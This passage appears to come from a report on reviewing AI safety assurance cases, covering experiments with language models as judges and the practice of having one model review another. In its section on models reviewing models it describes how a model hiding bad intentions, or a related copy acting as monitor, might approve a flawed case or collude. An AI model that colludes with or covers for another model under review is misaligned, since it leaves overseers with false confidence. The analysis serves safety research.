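| Evident | 102 | 0 |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| Codex | 124 | 18 |

When the model decided, it dismissed slightly more false alarms but also 35 to 45 per cent of the real bugs. In a safety review, that loss would far outweigh the gain. Reviewers of assurance cases could adopt the same rule and let a model dismiss a defeater only if it supplies evidence that a person or an ordinary program can check. That should work for a doubt about version records, but it will not work for a doubt about whether a list of hazards is complete, because no tool can test for that.

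### Language models as judges

*LLMs as Judges* reports the largest experiment so far on whether models can review a whole argument. It tested four models on four published assurance cases, which covered a messaging server, a pump for pain medicine, a lane-keeping system, and part of a self-driving car. Each model reviewed each case against each of Kelly's four stages, using three styles of instruction and repeating every combination five times, for a total of 960 reviews.

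The models' average ratings all fell between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale from 1 for a perfect case to 5 for a hopeless one. Despite these similar averages, the models disagreed a lot. In nine of 12 comparisons, their agreement was lower than chance would predict, as measured by a version of kappa for several raters.

The written comments were more useful than the ratings. DeepSeek-R1, for example, pointed out that the pump's makers claimed to have dealt with the risk of overdose but had offered nothing to support the claim. Detailed instructions made the comments much more informative. However, all four models sometimes referred to parts of a case that did not exist, and they failed to list every duplicated label when told to, which a very simple program could do.

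These results are weak evidence of how many flaws a model would find. The researchers had no agreed list of the flaws in each case, so they could not calculate detection or false-alarm rates. One researcher graded all 960 reviews. The cases were also small, with 24 to 76 elements. The newest of the four models came out in spring 2025, and current models are much stronger.

Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Lehman (2025), had already criticized this kind of evidence in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. They surveyed 14 works and found that only eight described any test of whether the idea worked. Some tests were quizzes about notation whose answers were in online manuals. In others, researchers asked a model to reproduce something people had already written. One group had a model look for defeaters to 58 claims about CERN's collider, and reported that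 it completely identified more than half of the known defeaters. But the examples in these tests predated the models, so the model may have read those defeaters during training. Most of the examples were also far smaller than a real safety case.

Graydon and Lehman expected language models to struggle with unusual cases because the models reproduce patterns from their training data. That prediction may not hold for newer models. Graydon and Lehman's criticism of the tests still applies, because the experiments published since then have used the same collider case and other small published examples.

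They make two further points that hold however good the models are. First, supervising a machine's review is a different task from reviewing, and nobody has measured how well people do it. Second, researchers should test the model against a printed checklist as well as against unaided people, because if the model helps by reminding people of common defeaters, a checklist might do the same for almost nothing.

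In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) asks whether people produce good cases despite the struggle or because of it. Automation would be a relief in the first case, but in the second it could remove the effort that forces people to understand the system. The experience of two of DeepMind's reviewers offers some support for the second possibility. They tried to weigh the evidence formally and found the results of little direct use, but thought the exercise had made them examine the evidence from different angles. A reviewer who approves a model's summary does not go through that exercise. Bloomfield says engineers should for now justify using AI on an assurance case, but nevertheless expects the burden of proof to shift, so that they may in future have to justify not using it.

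### Models that review models

Developers increasingly use one AI model to check another. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review its August 2026 risk report. The company had earlier relied largely on Opus 4.5 to grade some tests of whether Opus 4.6 would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself.

An AI reviewer doesn't depend on a salary, so it lacks some of the motives that make human reviewers lenient. But its developer chose its training, and if it is closely related to the model under review, it may have the same blind spots. If a second review misses the same flaws as the first, it only adds false confidence in the case.

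The problem is worse when the case argues that a model is not hiding bad intentions. If that claim is false, a copy of the model reviewing the case would have a reason to approve it, so a favourable review is about as likely as if the claim were true. Such a review has a weight of roughly zero on Good's measure. METR also thought it plausible that a message that could trigger bad behaviour in one copy of Claude would affect the copies that monitor it. Even a different model may not be a safe reviewer.

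People can verify a model's criticisms even if they don't trust the model. If it reports that a test covered only easy cases, for example, they can look at the test and check whether this is true. Developers can therefore use a related model to look for flaws, as long as they don't treat a failure to find any as evidence that there are none.

METR recommends using several different models for important checks, ideally with people verifying the results, to reduce the risk that models collude or that one model misses something important. Models from different companies are probably more independent than two versions of Claude, but they train on much of the same text. The disagreements in *LLMs as Judges* do not show that models miss different flaws, because models can disagree at random and still miss the same ones. Researchers could test this by planting flaws in a case and counting how many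 every model misses.

### When nobody can predict the system

Most of these remedies depend on people understanding the system well enough to divide it into parts. Bloomfield and Rushby write that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how the system works, its hazards and how the developer has dealt with them. They have in mind systems such as flight controls, whose designers follow rational principles and match the design to its surroundings. Rushby's deductive steps likewise require a predictable system in a predictable environment.

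Machine learning makes it harder to reuse findings from earlier reviews, and adding reviewers does not fix this. An engineer who corrects one part of an ordinary program can often show that the other parts are unchanged. Training adjusts a huge number of values at once, so a developer who retrains a model to make it better at programming may also change how it responds to a medical question. A reviewer then cannot assume that last month's findings still apply to the parts of the case that nobody edited. A new AI model may therefore need a more thorough review than a new version of an aircraft's software, even though its developer wants to release it much sooner.

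Reviewers can still insist on a narrower claim. "This model cannot change the company's software without an engineer's approval" is much easier to support than "this model will not sabotage the company's software", because it is mostly about access controls that people can inspect. A developer can also surround an unpredictable component with a simple, conventionally built guard. A delivery robot might have a separate circuit that cuts the power above walking speed, regardless of what its software does, and reviewers can examine that circuit by traditional methods. A guard works only if it can detect the danger. A simple device can measure speed, but it can't determine whether a model's advice to a chemist is harmful.

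Reviewers can also check whether the evidence is up to date. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of how Anthropic assessed the chemical and biological risks of its Mythos 5.1 model, expressed concern that the company had developed no new automated tests for one of those risks since at least 28 May 2026. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, and thezvi remarked that the gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

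Better records would make these checks quicker. The Defeater Cards proposed by Gohar and colleagues link each doubt to the system version in which it was found and list the events after which it should be reconsidered. A reviewer of the next release could start with the doubts whose listed events had occurred. For a retrained model, that might be most of them, but the reviewer would at least know before the release how much work remained.
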